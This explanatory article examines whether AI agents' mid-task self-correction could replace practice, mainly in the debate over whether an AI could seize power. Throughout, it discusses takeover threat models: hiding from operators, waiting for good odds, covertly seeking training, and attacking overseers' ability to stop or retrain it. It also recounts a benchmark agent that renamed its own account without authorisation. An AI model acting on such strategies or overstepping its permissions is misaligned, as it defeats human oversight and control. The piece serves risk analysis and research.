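# Self-correction during a task as a substitute for practice in AI agents

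## What self-correction during a task is, and why practice is at issue

Self-correction during a task is the ability of an AI agent to notice its own errors, find their cause and fix them mid-task, without help and without starting over. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as a web browser, a command line or an email account, which works through a job in many steps instead of answering a single question. Long jobs give an agent many chances to make mistakes, so researchers study self-correction mainly as a matter of reliability. It has also come up in the debate over whether an AI could seize power from humans.

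### The objection and the reply

An attempt to seize power would involve many steps, such as acquiring money and computing hardware, staying hidden from the people who run the system, winning over some opponents and outmanoeuvring others, and keeping power once governments respond. An AI may have practised some of these steps separately, but it has never performed them together. It also cannot rehearse the whole attempt in the world, because a failed trial would alert the people it needs to surprise. Complicated undertakings tend to go wrong the first time, and the objection is that this one probably would too.

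The argument dates back to at least 2022, when *Contra EY*, a reply to an essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, asked in its full title whether AGI can destroy us "without trial & error" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a system about as capable as people in all areas). *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic*, a post on the other side of the dispute, summarizes the argument as the claim that an AGI could not work out nanotechnology or new kinds of robot from existing data and then take over on the first try. On this view, it would have to experiment at length, and people would have many opportunities to notice and stop it. The argument is reassuring only if the AI needs practice and people can see it practicing. If an agent can do without practice, people lose those warning signs.

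According to the self-correction reply, a capable enough agent would not need practice. People carry out projects they have never rehearsed by noticing when something is wrong, working out why, and changing course. An agent that could do the same would not have to get each step right the first time, as long as it corrected each mistake before the mistake did lasting harm. Whether agents can do this is partly an empirical question, and researchers have made many of the relevant measurements.

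### How an agent works and where errors come in

An agent works in a loop. It has a goal, takes an action, receives an observation (a web page, an error message, the output of a program) and chooses its next action in the light of everything so far. One continuous attempt of this kind, from the first step to the last with no reset, is a run. The recorded sequence of reasoning, actions and observations is its trace. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, write the loop as

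aₜ₊₁ ~ π( · | g, τₜ)

where g is the goal, τₜ the trace up to step t, and π the agent's policy, which draws the next action a on the basis of those two things. The model's weights normally stay fixed during a run, so whatever the agent learns along the way it learns by reading its own trace. That cuts both ways. An observation that exposes a mistake stays available for later steps, but so does a false belief, and a false belief from step 5 looks at step 50 much like any other entry.

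An AI agent consists of a model and a harness, the ordinary software around the model that runs the tools, stores notes and repeats failed calls. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) stress that the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness. A test of self-correction therefore measures the model and harness together.

Engineers of dependable systems distinguish faults, errors and failures, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction to agents. A fault is a cause, such as a wrong decision. An error is the resulting deviation in the state of things, such as a wrong date in a form or a false belief in the agent's notes. A failure is a breach of the task's requirements. Correction during a run has to happen after an error occurs and before it leads to a failure. An agent that sends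 a malformed command, reads the error message and sends a proper command has made an error but avoided a failure. Sometimes an error is immediately a failure, leaving no time for correction. For example, Wang and colleagues count unauthorized disclosure of private data as a failure, however good the agent's final answer is.

In a recorded web task that Duan and colleagues describe, an agent searching for flights clicked on the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA", the code for Seattle's airport. One step later the agent recognised the problem, and three steps after that it reopened the airline's site and resumed its search. Detection is recognising that something has gone wrong, diagnosis is finding which step went wrong and why, and repair is removing the error or its effect.

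Real runs can be less orderly. Duan and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that keeps switching between two product pages after it has established that one product is over budget and the other meets every requirement. It eventually picks the right product, but nothing in the trace shows that it ever recognized it was repeating itself. Duan and colleagues count this as recovery, which is fair, but it gives less reason to expect recovery next time than an explicit diagnosis would.

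Four terms for how agents handle errors recur in the literature, and booking a trip can illustrate them. Reflection means that the agent rereads its own steps and judges them. For example, it sees that the search results make no sense and concludes that it typed the airport code in the wrong place. Verification means checking whether a step had its intended effect, as when the agent opens the booking after paying to see whether the date is right. Backtracking means returning to an earlier state and continuing differently from there, as when the agent goes back to the empty search form and fills it in again. Replanning means changing the steps still to come. If the direct flight has sold out, for instance, the agent looks for a connection and moves the hotel booking by a day.

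Reflection may use only the trace, whereas verification usually fetches new evidence. Chen and colleagues report that self-correction does not reliably improve a model's reasoning unless it is grounded in something outside the model. External feedback is information from outside the model about whether a step worked, such as an error message or a test result. An agent that uses external feedback can still be correcting itself, just as a person who hears a crash and looks round has still noticed the accident without help.

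### Trying again is a form of practice

Some of the best-known work on agents that learn from their mistakes studies correction between attempts at a task rather than within one. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) tested an agent built on GPT-3 on 134 household tasks, such as finding a spatula in a drawer or chilling a tomato in the fridge, in a text-only simulation. When an attempt went badly, the agent wrote itself a note about what it had done wrong. The program then reset the simulation, and the agent started again with its last three notes. Over 12 consecutive trials, it completed 130 of the tasks. The same agent without the notes also got fresh trials, but it stopped improving between the sixth and the seventh.

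Each reset restored the simulated kitchen to its original state, so the earlier attempts did no lasting harm. They served as practice for the later ones, in the plain sense that they were attempts at the same task. Within a single run the agent was weak. In a common kind of failure, it believed it was holding an object it had never picked up, carried on for many steps, and could not backtrack to find the mistake. It also did not always detect its own mistakes. In the version that completed 130 tasks, a hand-written rule triggered reflection when the agent had repeated an action with the same result for more than three cycles, or had taken more than 30 actions. In a separate experiment on factual questions, the program compared each answer with the correct one and told the agent whether it had failed.

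Programming is a borderline case. An agent that drafts a function, runs it against its own tests and rewrites it has certainly tried again, but the bad draft had no effect on the world and the whole process can fit inside one run. For any such result, it is useful to ask whether the agent had to face the consequences of its failed attempt. An AI that tried to seize power and failed would have to face them, unlike the agent in the simulated kitchen.

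### What practice and rehearsal supply

Self-correction can replace practice only if it provides what practice provides or makes that unnecessary. People whose work leaves little room for a failed attempt place great importance on rehearsal, which means practicing a whole specific plan before carrying it out. William McRaven, the retired US admiral who oversaw the raid that killed Osama bin Laden, told the Academy of Achievement that a special operation takes detailed planning and rehearsals, and that anyone who thinks a cavalier approach will do "has never been in the business". Surgery offers firmer evidence because surgeons have run trials.

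Practice most obviously produces skill, which means fewer errors per step. Participants in *Patient-specific mental rehearsal with interactive visual aids* prepared for an operation with a three-dimensional model of the patient's anatomy and a checklist for mentally rehearsing the procedure. They did no better than a comparison group on straightforward anatomy of a kind they had met before, but they scored higher and made fewer errors on awkward anatomy, such as a double artery. Preparation helped when the case was unfamiliar, which is the situation the objection is about.

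An AI that could not practice a task in the world could still rehearse it in thought. In a comment on the post *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes*, a reader imagined plans that a human could reliably carry out given 1,000 years to think and then 100 simultaneous first tries, only one of which had to work. The post's author replied that theoretical knowledge comes mostly from trying things and recording what happened, so there would be none to draw on for anything radically new. Trials on people do not settle the question. *Effect of mental rehearsal on team performance and non‐technical skills*, a systematic review of surgical teams, found better teamwork in three of seven trials and no significant difference in the other four. However, a machine might simulate a task far more accurately than a surgeon can imagine it.

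Physical rehearsal also turns up problems nobody had foreseen. *Assessment and application of non-technical skills in robotic-assisted surgery* describes a study in which Zattoni and colleagues ran 20 simulations of an emergency where the team has to abandon the robot partway through a prostate removal and switch to open surgery. The time this took fell by 55.2%. The lack of a fixed order of tasks caused 70% of the errors, and 50% came from people and equipment getting in each other's way and from lost sterility (the categories overlap). After the first simulation, the team set clearer roles, worked on leadership and knowledge, and rearranged the operating theatre. A surgeon who noticed during a real emergency that the equipment was in the wrong place would be right, but too late to use that knowledge. The procedure the team practised was itself a way of recovering when things go wrong.

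Practice can also miss problems. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* describes the Mars Observer, a probe that cost $813 million and flew for 330 days before a valve leak ended the mission. The leak appeared only in the real flight, where no engineer could reach the valve. Practice and correction are therefore both imperfect defences, and some problems get past both.

Coordination is separate from individual skill. Edwards, Soussi and colleagues (2023), in *Collaborative Team Training in Virtual Reality is Superior to Individual Learning*, randomly assigned 40 people to learn a hip replacement either with computer-controlled avatars or live in pairs. Everyone had five sessions over six weeks and then operated on a realistic model with real equipment. Those who had trained in pairs did better. Teams of AI agents also have coordination problems. Wang and colleagues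 found runs in which a managing agent passed on a garbled task description, so its specialists never received the actual question.

People also learn from practice how likely they are to succeed. *Will an Overconfident AGI Mistakenly Expect to Conquer the World* (2023) compares an early AGI to a child with an IQ of 200 and unusual access to resources. It predicts that such a system would excel where experience gives it decent feedback, as in manipulating public opinion, and do worse at fighting wars, which requires causal models that are hard to test. Without direct evidence of its chances, the system might rely on claims about how easily a superintelligence could build nanotechnology, and so attempt a conquest that would probably fail. Self-correction during the task can't prevent this mistake, because the agent has already decided to begin. At most, the agent could notice early that the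 attempt was going badly and withdraw, if its first moves were reversible and nobody had seen them.

### The agent that renamed itself

Wang and colleagues recount a run in which the agent never corrected itself, from The Agent Company, a 2025 benchmark that simulates a software firm. The agent had to use the company chat to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. It had administrator rights in the chat. It opened the user administration page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of searching the directory for Alex. It then sent its question to a different colleague, whom it addressed as Alex. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still under the wrong name.

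The agent had the evidence it needed to detect the error. That evidence appeared in two observations in the trace, according to Wang and colleagues, but the agent reacted to neither. The lack of a reply was also evidence, since a person who had checked twenty times for a colleague's answer to a simple question would begin to wonder whether the message had gone to the right place. Nothing in the account of the run suggests that the agent ever wondered this.

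Because the agent didn't detect the error, it had no reason to diagnose one. A useful diagnosis would have traced the missing reply to the misdirected message, and then to the decision to rename an account when the task called for looking a person up. Waiting longer made sense only if the message had reached the right person, as the agent falsely believed.

To repair the damage, the agent would have had to find the real Alex and ask again, and also restore the account's old name. Restarting the agent from an earlier point would have achieved only the first, because, as Wang and colleagues point out, restoring an agent's own state does not undo changes it has made elsewhere. Only two of the agent's 98 actions, the renaming and the message, changed anything outside it, and those two caused the damage. The task did not authorise the renaming, so it would have counted against the run even if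 Alex had replied within a minute. A single run from an older benchmark cannot show how common such behaviour is, but most of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues analysed also contained evidence of the error that the agent did not use.

### How much correction a long task needs

Some arithmetic gives a feel for how good correction must be. Let p be the chance that the agent makes an error at any one step, d the chance that it detects an error, and r the chance that it repairs an error it has detected, with diagnosis counted as part of r. An error survives when the agent misses it or fails to mend it. The residual error rate per step is then p(1 − dr), and the chance of finishing N steps with no surviving error is (1 − p(1 − dr))ᴺ. With an error rate of 5% per step, the results are these:

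| Share of errors corrected (dr) | Residual error rate per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.6% | practically 0 |
| 0.55 | 2.25% | 10% | practically 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.5% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.99 | 0.05% | 95% | 61% |

Correcting somewhat more than half of all errors is nearly useless over 100 steps. Correcting 90% helps much more, but the share corrected is the share of errors noticed (d) times the share of those fixed (r), so reaching 90% takes about 95% on each. An agent that notices every error and fixes half of them does no better than one that notices half and fixes all of those.

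The formula also allows practice and correction to be compared. Practice lowers p and correction raises dr, though practice may raise dr too, as it did for the surgeons with their emergency. An agent that errs on 5% of steps and corrects nine in ten of its errors does as well as a well-practised agent that errs on 0.5% and corrects none. To that extent correction can substitute for practice, but longer tasks require the agent to correct a larger share of its errors. For a 90% chance of success over 1,000 steps, the unpractised agent would have to correct about 99.8% of them.

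All this assumes that errors are independent, which they may well not be. Wang and colleagues treat the version without correction, in which an agent that is 99% reliable per step has less than an even chance of a clean run at 69 steps, only as a baseline. They warn that the true figure could be well above or below it if errors are dependent. They cite the early coding agent SWE-agent running on GPT-4, whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Part of that drop could be because failed edits are more common on harder tasks. The renamed account suggests a worse kind of dependence, in which one false belief both causes the error and hides it, so d is lowest where the agent most needs it to be high.

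The formula also omits false alarms. An agent that constantly checks itself will sometimes "repair" work that was fine. If it corrects nine real errors in ten but also spoils one correct step in 200, the spoiled steps lower its chance of success over 100 steps from 61% to about 38%.

It also assumes that each correction comes before the next step builds on the mistake. Wang and colleagues relax this assumption with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, while a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing irreversibly and a chance r of becoming clean again, where r now covers both detection and repair. About 10% of runs survive 100 steps when r is zero, and about 60% do when r is 25%. These numbers are illustrative. Survival rises because a contaminated run now has a five-in-six chance of becoming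 clean before it fails, so slow correction can be enough when errors take a while to become irreversible.

The assumption that matters most in the case of seizing power is that the agent can repair every error. People alerted by a clumsy move do not forget what they saw. If one error in ten cannot be repaired, an agent that catches every error and repairs the rest still gets through 100 steps only 61% of the time.

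## Three views on whether correction can replace practice

Writers on AI risk disagree about whether an agent could correct enough of its errors to succeed at a task it had never practised. Some think it could, given enough intelligence and time to think (the correction view). Others think competence comes from trying and failing, so even a brilliant agent's first attempt at something new will probably go badly (the practice view). A third view is that the answer varies by task, depending mainly on whether the agent can check its results and undo its actions (the conditional view).

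The three views disagree about d and r in the formula for the residual error rate, p(1 − dr). On the correction view, an agent can detect and repair nearly all its errors even in unfamiliar tasks, so dr is close to 1. On the practice view, detecting and repairing errors are skills like any other, so d and r are low where the error rate p is high. On the conditional view, d and r vary so much between steps that an average over the whole task is misleading.

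### Correction is enough

Few people, if any, defend the purest form of this view, that an agent needs only the ability to fix its mistakes as it goes. In the closest arguments, the agent also needs long thought beforehand, several plans at once, or patience.

The reader of *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes* who imagined 1,000 years of thinking and 100 simultaneous first tries agreed with the post that every system will find some problems too hard, but doubted that seizing power had to be one of them. The reader argued that even if the universe is endlessly complex, an AI has to master only the part its plan involves. If a person with that much time and that many tries could carry out even one workable plan, a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) should find it within hours, or within days if it has to hide the computing it uses.

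Much of the success here comes from the parallel tries. If each of n plans independently has a chance q of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With 100 plans that each have a 5% chance, that comes to 99.4%, so a planner whose plans usually fail would almost certainly succeed without correcting any of them.

But plans made by one mind are not independent. If all 100 depend on a belief that has a 50% chance of being false, such as how a certain army will react, the chance that any of them succeeds cannot exceed 50%. The formula also assumes that a failed plan does no harm to the others. If each plan has a 5% chance of exposing the whole scheme, the chance that at least one does so is also 99.4%. Starting all the plans at once helps only if they finish before people can react to the first failure, which is easier with plans that take an hour than with plans that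 take a year.

The same reader also argued that learning facts about a task reduces the number of failures it takes to become good at it, since schools and books would otherwise be useless. How far it can reduce them is an open question. The reader suspects that existing data contain a great deal of practical knowledge that nobody has extracted, enough to work out how to do many things that no one has tried. An agent that could extract this knowledge would start an unfamiliar task with a fairly low error rate.

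Another participant in that discussion expects an extremely capable superintelligence to make almost no mistakes, because it could practice in simulation. Atoms of the same kind behave identically, so simulating millions of them requires estimating only a few numbers, which takes few observations. The AI could use atoms to simulate molecules, molecules to simulate cells, cells to simulate people and people to simulate the world, simplifying at each level so that the next one takes little compute. The one exception, according to the participant, is that an AI could not safely simulate a superintelligence smarter than itself, because running the simulation would amount to building it.

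Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on AI risk, makes a fuller case from more ordinary assumptions. It rules out advanced nanotechnology, runaway self-improvement and superhuman persuasion, and considers an agent that can do any mental task a person can, about 100 times faster. The agent also has fast reactions, a perfect memory of all public data, and better strategic planning than any human. Its speed would matter a great deal for correction, because it could think through in under 15 minutes what would take its opponents a day. It could notice a mistake, work out the cause and change its plan before its opponents had finished their first meeting about it.

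Still, Nintil rejects the assumption that a sufficiently intelligent system will always find a way. People know the laws of physics fairly well, and they can foresee the broad steps such an agent would take, such as acquiring resources, hacking, bribing and impersonating people. What the system can do also depends on its setting, and it could do very little in the middle of the Amazon jungle or in seventeenth-century London. On this account, speed gives the AI an advantage, but the AI might still lose.

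Finally, a patient agent that knows its own weaknesses can choose plans that avoid them, or wait until it has overcome them. It might get people to train it in a missing skill without telling them why it wanted to learn. This is a good reply to anyone who expects an AI to blunder into a hopeless attempt. But anyone who makes this argument also concedes much of the practice view, because the agent still practises, even though people don't recognise what the practice is for.

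### An agent needs practice

In *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes* (January 2025), the writer juggins treats intelligence as know-how, the ability to act successfully, so memorised information is valuable only to the extent that it improves action. People acquire know-how by acting, failing and adjusting, and it carries over to similar problems but not to all problems. However able a system becomes, juggins argues, some harder problems will lie just beyond what it can do reliably, and it will fail at first if it tries them. These problems make up the AI's "stretch zone", and juggins expects even a superintelligence to have one.

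juggins concludes that superintelligence is *more* dangerous because it makes mistakes. It could defeat people on purpose, but it could also kill them by accident while trying out physics that no human understands, and people could not recognise the error as it happened. juggins accepts that an AI might bungle a deliberate attack so badly that people survived, but gives this little weight in the long run because defeating humanity would soon be well within the AI's abilities.

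An exchange in *Don't cut yourself on the jagged frontier* discusses the danger of accidents. If a person could think of a safe way to test a dangerous machine before switching it on, a superintelligence could think of a better one, so it would skip the test only if it had a very odd mixture of abilities. The exchange allows one exception, for technology that takes superhuman ability to invent and even greater ability to make safe. With such technology, an agent could get into trouble it could not yet get out of.

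Other supporters of the practice view are more optimistic about what it means for people. They point out that every complex program has bugs and every human has mental flaws, so anyone who expects an AGI to have neither needs a very good reason. Developers find and remove the flaws that affect a system's usual work, but other flaws survive because nothing reveals them. Bobby Fischer, a world chess champion, believed wild conspiracy theories that did his chess no harm. An AI built to do science or run a business could have equally strange beliefs about war or government without anyone noticing, including the AI.

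One might expect the AI to discover these flaws as soon as it acted on them. The difficulty is that it has to correct itself with the same flawed mind. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, shows when this goes wrong:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose an agent gives the truth a probability of one in a million, then makes a series of independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of two in favor of the truth. After about 20 observations, it considers the truth as likely as not. If it starts from a probability of zero, no number of observations will change that probability. It will explain each one away, as a flat-earther does with photographs from space, and more time to think gives it more time to invent explanations.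 Practice won't automatically fix such a belief either, but it gives other people a chance to notice the problem and retrain the system.

An agent may also notice a flaw in itself and be unable to remove it. A habit of mind is much harder to fix than an error it produces, such as a wrong date in a form. Very successful people, for example, are often overconfident. An AI could be overconfident too, be well aware of it, and find that every way of correcting it would damage abilities it needs more.

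Supporters of the practice view also doubt that an AI could rehearse everything in simulation. The Schrödinger equation describes how electrons behave, and an exact solution for several electrons has to assign a value to every combination of their positions. On a crude grid with ten points along each of the three dimensions, one electron takes 1,000 values and two take a million. Three water molecules have 30 electrons and would take 10⁹⁰ values, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Physicists therefore use approximations, which are often very good. But more computing power does not guarantee that these will reach any desired accuracy, and someone eventually has to compare them with an experiment. For other problems, the necessary information is missing. For example, a chat log rarely contains enough to guess someone's computer password on the first try.

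Rehearsal in simulation could still work, since a plan based on a rough model can succeed. But an AI attempting something very new would probably also need to experiment in the real world.

A further worry is that a takeover might demand many skills: strategic planning, influence over people, control of physical machinery, hacking, research, engineering, the management of large organisations, and communication with humans and other AIs. Abilities in these fields are related; if they were not, only one agent in 10²⁴ would be in the top 0.1% in all eight. GPT-4, for example, was better than GPT-3 at almost everything the earlier model could not already do perfectly, whereas a person tends to improve in one or two fields at a time. Developers also have commercial reasons to train AIs in all eight skills, and seizing power has much more in common with running a multinational company than with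 playing chess. The stronger objection is that if specialised AIs are better at each skill than any generalist, an AI that tries to seize power alone may face opponents that are better at hacking and strategy.

Skill in the parts does not guarantee skill in the whole, either. An AI could read every manual on backflips and still fail at its first attempt in a robot body. Nobody has a training set for running a secret worldwide conspiracy, which would involve large numbers of unpredictable people. Supporters of the practice view contrast Go with driving. Computers went from beating good Go players to beating the best in months, because a program can play against itself at enormous speed. Self-driving cars took far longer than expected, partly because strange events on the road occur only at the pace of ordinary traffic. A seizure of power would resemble driving, because its unexpected events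 would also occur at real-world speed.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that AI models do not learn on the job. A new employee who corrects a mistake in the first week is less likely to make a similar one in the second. An agent with fixed weights can also correct its mistake, but it has to reread the lesson in its notes or trace each time it needs it.

An agent that could learn as the employee does would have a large advantage on long tasks. An agent with a residual error rate of 0.5% per step has a 0.7% chance of finishing 1,000 steps without a surviving error. If it learned quickly enough to halve that rate after every 100 steps, its chance would be about 37%. Patel's argument was about the models of 2025, though, and would no longer apply if developers found a way for models to keep learning while they work.

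### It depends on the task

The conditional view follows from what correction involves. An agent cannot detect an error that leaves no visible sign or repair one whose effects are permanent. So correction should work best where results are easy to check, actions are easy to undo, and training has included similar recoveries. It should work badly where these conditions are missing, even for a very capable agent.

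Checking is easy in a game, where the rules define what counts as winning, and in much of programming, where a test either passes or fails. An agent trying to win over a general has no such test. The general's friendly reply could mean agreement, politeness or a trap, and the agent may not find out which for months.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a similar contrast in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verifiable results and its performance on open-ended ones. In one of their tests, frontier agents did open-ended AI research and wrote papers about it, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

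This gives the conditional view some support, but less than it may seem. Kapoor and colleagues discuss how to measure progress towards AI that automates AI research, and they do not claim that agents fail at open-ended work because they cannot correct themselves. Another obvious explanation for the chasm is that models get far more practice at tasks whose answers a computer can check, because developers can train them on huge numbers of these tasks and reward every success automatically. If that explains most of the chasm, it is better evidence for the practice view than for the conditional view. The contrast also has no bearing on whether an agent can undo its actions or has trained on similar recoveries.

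The test also has to be the right one. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, gives the example of the software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool performed far worse in hospitals than in the company's own validation. It was not an agent, but an agent that rehearsed a plan in its own simulation would have a similar problem, because the simulation would contain only the difficulties the agent had thought of.

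Feedback can also be accurate but slow. Kapoor and colleagues discuss the view that AI may speed up drug discovery without speeding up clinical trials, which take years. They would like to make testing faster and see no reason to accept the delay as permanent. But while the delay lasts, an AI that thinks 100 times faster than a researcher still has to wait for the trial results. The speed advantage that Nintil describes is greatest where feedback arrives quickly, as it usually does in an attack on a computer, and smallest where feedback depends on slow human or biological processes.

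In a long plan, a few steps where the agent can't correct its errors can add more risk of failure than all the others combined. If an agent has a 5% chance of error on each of 1,000 steps, and corrects 99.9% of its errors on 990 of them but none on the other ten, its chance of finishing with no uncorrected error is 57%. Without those ten steps, it would be 95%. If the ten are also unfamiliar, so that the agent errs on 20% of them, the chance drops to about 10%. An agent could therefore perform very well on nearly every step of a takeover and still be likely to fail. A clever planner would look for a route with fewer such steps, but it is hard to say in advance how far it could reduce them.

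### The first critical try, applied to the AI

Yudkowsky's best-known argument about missing practice is about people. He argues that humanity gets only one real try at aligning a superintelligence, which means giving it goals that do not lead it to harm us. Researchers can experiment on weaker systems and learn from what goes wrong, but at some point they will build a system that could take over if it chose to. From then on, the outcome depends on what the system chooses, and if they have got its goals wrong, they will not be able to try again.

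Safe tests cannot settle in advance whether an AI can be trusted with power, because the AI being tested lacks the power that would make it dangerous. An AI that understands this may behave well until its situation changes. Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability* likens this to deciding whether to trust someone with a billion dollars by watching how they handle ten dollars.

Yudkowsky claims that experiments on weaker systems may not teach us enough, though people often misread him as saying they teach us nothing. The phrase "critical try" can make a situation sound worse than it is. A try is critical if failure rules out another one, so even a sip from a new bottle of water is a critical try, since the water might contain a deadly poison. We drink it anyway because poison is so unlikely. A critical try is worrying when failure is reasonably likely and the situation is very different from everything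 that came before. People do sometimes succeed at the first attempt, as the engineers and astronauts behind the Moon landing did after preparing in lower-stakes conditions that were similar enough to the real thing.

A reader of *Irretrievability* asked whether its argument also applies to an AI that attempts a takeover. It seems to, because the AI would be doing something new, could not safely test the whole plan, and would face opponents who might act differently once they knew the stakes. If people will probably fail at their first critical try for these reasons, the AI will probably fail at its own. Anyone who accepts the argument in one case but not the other needs to identify a relevant difference between them.

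A takeover is a contest, and when one side fails in a contest, the other usually succeeds. *Irretrievability* uses the example of the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building in 1929. French commanders expected a German army to need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through the Ardennes forest, which would leave time to bring up troops. In May 1940 the Germans crossed it faster than that, and France fell. Germany, like France, had only one try, and it succeeded.

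An AI with many flaws could succeed against a sufficiently poor defence. In *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, Kendiukhov argues that people concerned with AI risk should pay more attention to such cases because humanity's response to the threat may be extremely incompetent. If that is right, an agent's error rate alone can't show that people are safe, since their safety also depends on how well they would respond.

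The AI can also wait to begin until its chances look good. Developers may not know which of their systems is the first that could take over, so their critical try could happen without their noticing. Waiting is also risky for the AI, because a more capable AI with different goals may appear, or developers may change the first one's goals. An AI that fears this might attack before it is ready.

Developers practise on AIs that are weaker than the one they will eventually have to trust. An AI whose job is to negotiate, manage staff or defend computer networks practises on people, and it would face much the same people in a takeover. Those people would behave differently once alarmed, but that change is probably smaller than the one developers face as AIs become more intelligent.

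The number of attempts also matters, because a failure may end one AI's chances, but other AIs can try later, and people have to stop every attempt. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, people would stop 20 in a row only 36% of the time. That calculation leaves out what people would learn from each failure, which might make later attempts much harder.

People could also lose control without any distinct attempt to take it, if many AIs each took a little power and no plan covered the whole process. There would then be nothing to rehearse. If this happened over years rather than days, people would have more time to notice each case and correct it.

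Finally, an AI and its overseers each depend on means of correction that they could lose. In 1982, engineers sent a software update to the Viking 1 lander on Mars to protect its ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the lander's antenna, so the lander could not receive another update to fix the mistake, and the engineers lost contact permanently. People who oversee an AI rely on being able to stop or retrain it. The AI relies on computers and information that people may be able to cut off or falsify. An intelligent opponent would attack these means of correction first, so an agent that was excellent at correcting its own mistakes in ordinary work might be unable to do so in a conflict, and the same is true of its overseers.

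### The factual questions that divide the views

Much of this disagreement comes down to matters of fact, and researchers can study most of them in existing agents:

1. **How often does an agent notice an error that produces no error message?** The correction view needs the answer to be "nearly always". If agents mainly notice errors that the software around them announces, the conditional view gains.
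2. **Does an agent know whether it has succeeded?** An agent that believes it has finished will not look for mistakes, however good it is at fixing them.
3. **Once an agent has noticed an error, can it find the cause?** Repairing a symptom leaves a false belief in place to produce the next error.
4. **What happens to the error rate as a run gets longer?** A stable or falling rate would favour the correction view. A rising one would mean that errors breed further errors faster than the agent can remove them.
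5. **How much can an agent learn about an unfamiliar setting within one run?** Patel's argument predicts rather little, at least while the weights stay fixed.
6. **Does skill at recovering from errors carry over to new kinds of task?** If it does, an agent could practise recovery on harmless tasks and use it on a dangerous one. If it does not, practice is necessary after all, only one level up.
7. **How does an agent behave when it cannot undo an action?** One that recognises such moments in advance and slows down can do with much less correction afterwards.

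Nobody can measure how many steps of a real takeover would be impossible to check or undo, or how competently people would respond, so two people could agree on all seven answers and still disagree about how likely an AI would be to succeed.

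## Do agents notice their own errors?

An agent can repair only the errors it notices. Researchers have measured the share of errors that agents notice in various ways since 2023. This share is d in the formula p(1 − dr). The earliest results made self-correction look nearly hopeless. Later results are better, but they depend heavily on whether something outside the model signals the error.

### Early results, from 2023

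Two studies of models from 2023 introduced distinctions that researchers still use, though the models themselves are long out of date. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model's answers improve when it reviews them. The model answered a question, looked for problems in its answer, and then answered again, without being told whether the first answer was right. On grade-school maths problems, two rounds of review lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 95.5% to 89%. GPT-3.5 lost only about a point on the maths, but on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge it fell from 75.8% to 41.8%. The wrong options in those questions often sound relevant, and the request to find fault seems to have pushed the model towards them.

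Earlier experiments had reported large gains from self-correction. Huang and colleagues traced these gains to a stopping rule in which the experimenters used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. The experimenters were therefore detecting the model's errors for it. The model never had a chance to revise a right answer, and it got another guess whenever it was wrong. Under this rule, GPT-3.5's score rose to 89.7% on the same multiple-choice questions.

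In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding mistakes separately from fixing them. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions to simple puzzles, such as sorting words alphabetically, written by Google's PaLM 2, and labelled the first wrong step in each, if any. Five models then had to identify that step or report that there was none. The best, GPT-4, was right 52.9% of the time. When given the mistake's location, models could often reach the right answer, so finding mistakes was the weaker skill. Models that had to examine every step separately raised many more false alarms about solutions with no mistakes.

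### A model's own errors and other people's

GPT-4 was checking another model's work in that experiment. Checking one's own may be harder, and Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, devised a way to measure the difference. Suppose the question is what 1 + 1 equals. In one version, the user's message contains the wrong answer, 3. In the other, the experimenter writes "The answer is 3" at the start of the model's own reply and lets the model continue. Everything else is the same, so a model that corrects the user but not itself has the necessary knowledge and is failing to use it. Tsui defines the blind spot as

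1 − (accuracy after its own error) / (accuracy after the user's error)

Across 14 openly available models without special training in reasoning, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. This means the models reached the right answer roughly a third as often when the error appeared to be their own as when it appeared to be someone else's.

Tsui attributes this to training. Developers had trained these models on polished answers, and the typical example contained no words such as "wait" or "however" that mark a change of mind. Adding only "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Training a small model on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced it by 76%. The model improved on maths problems even though nearly all of those examples were not about maths.

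Reasoning models, which are trained to think at length before they answer, had small or even negative blind spots. Qwen3-32B, for example, reached the right answer after an error in its own reply 4.5% of the time with reasoning off and 89.4% with it on. This is the largest change since 2023, and it means that Chen and colleagues' conclusion that self-correction is unreliable without outside evidence needs qualifying for errors of this kind.

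A model can have a small blind spot and still detect errors poorly, because the blind spot is only a ratio between its accuracy when the error seems to be its own and when it seems to be the user's. One small reasoning model in Tsui's test had a blind spot of almost zero, but it reached the right answer on only about 49% of the hardest problems in either case.

Planted errors also differ from natural ones, because a model that makes a mistake on its own often lacks something it would need to notice it. When Tsui took real errors that models had left uncorrected and presented them as someone else's, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. The models had the knowledge to catch those errors but may have lacked it for the rest.

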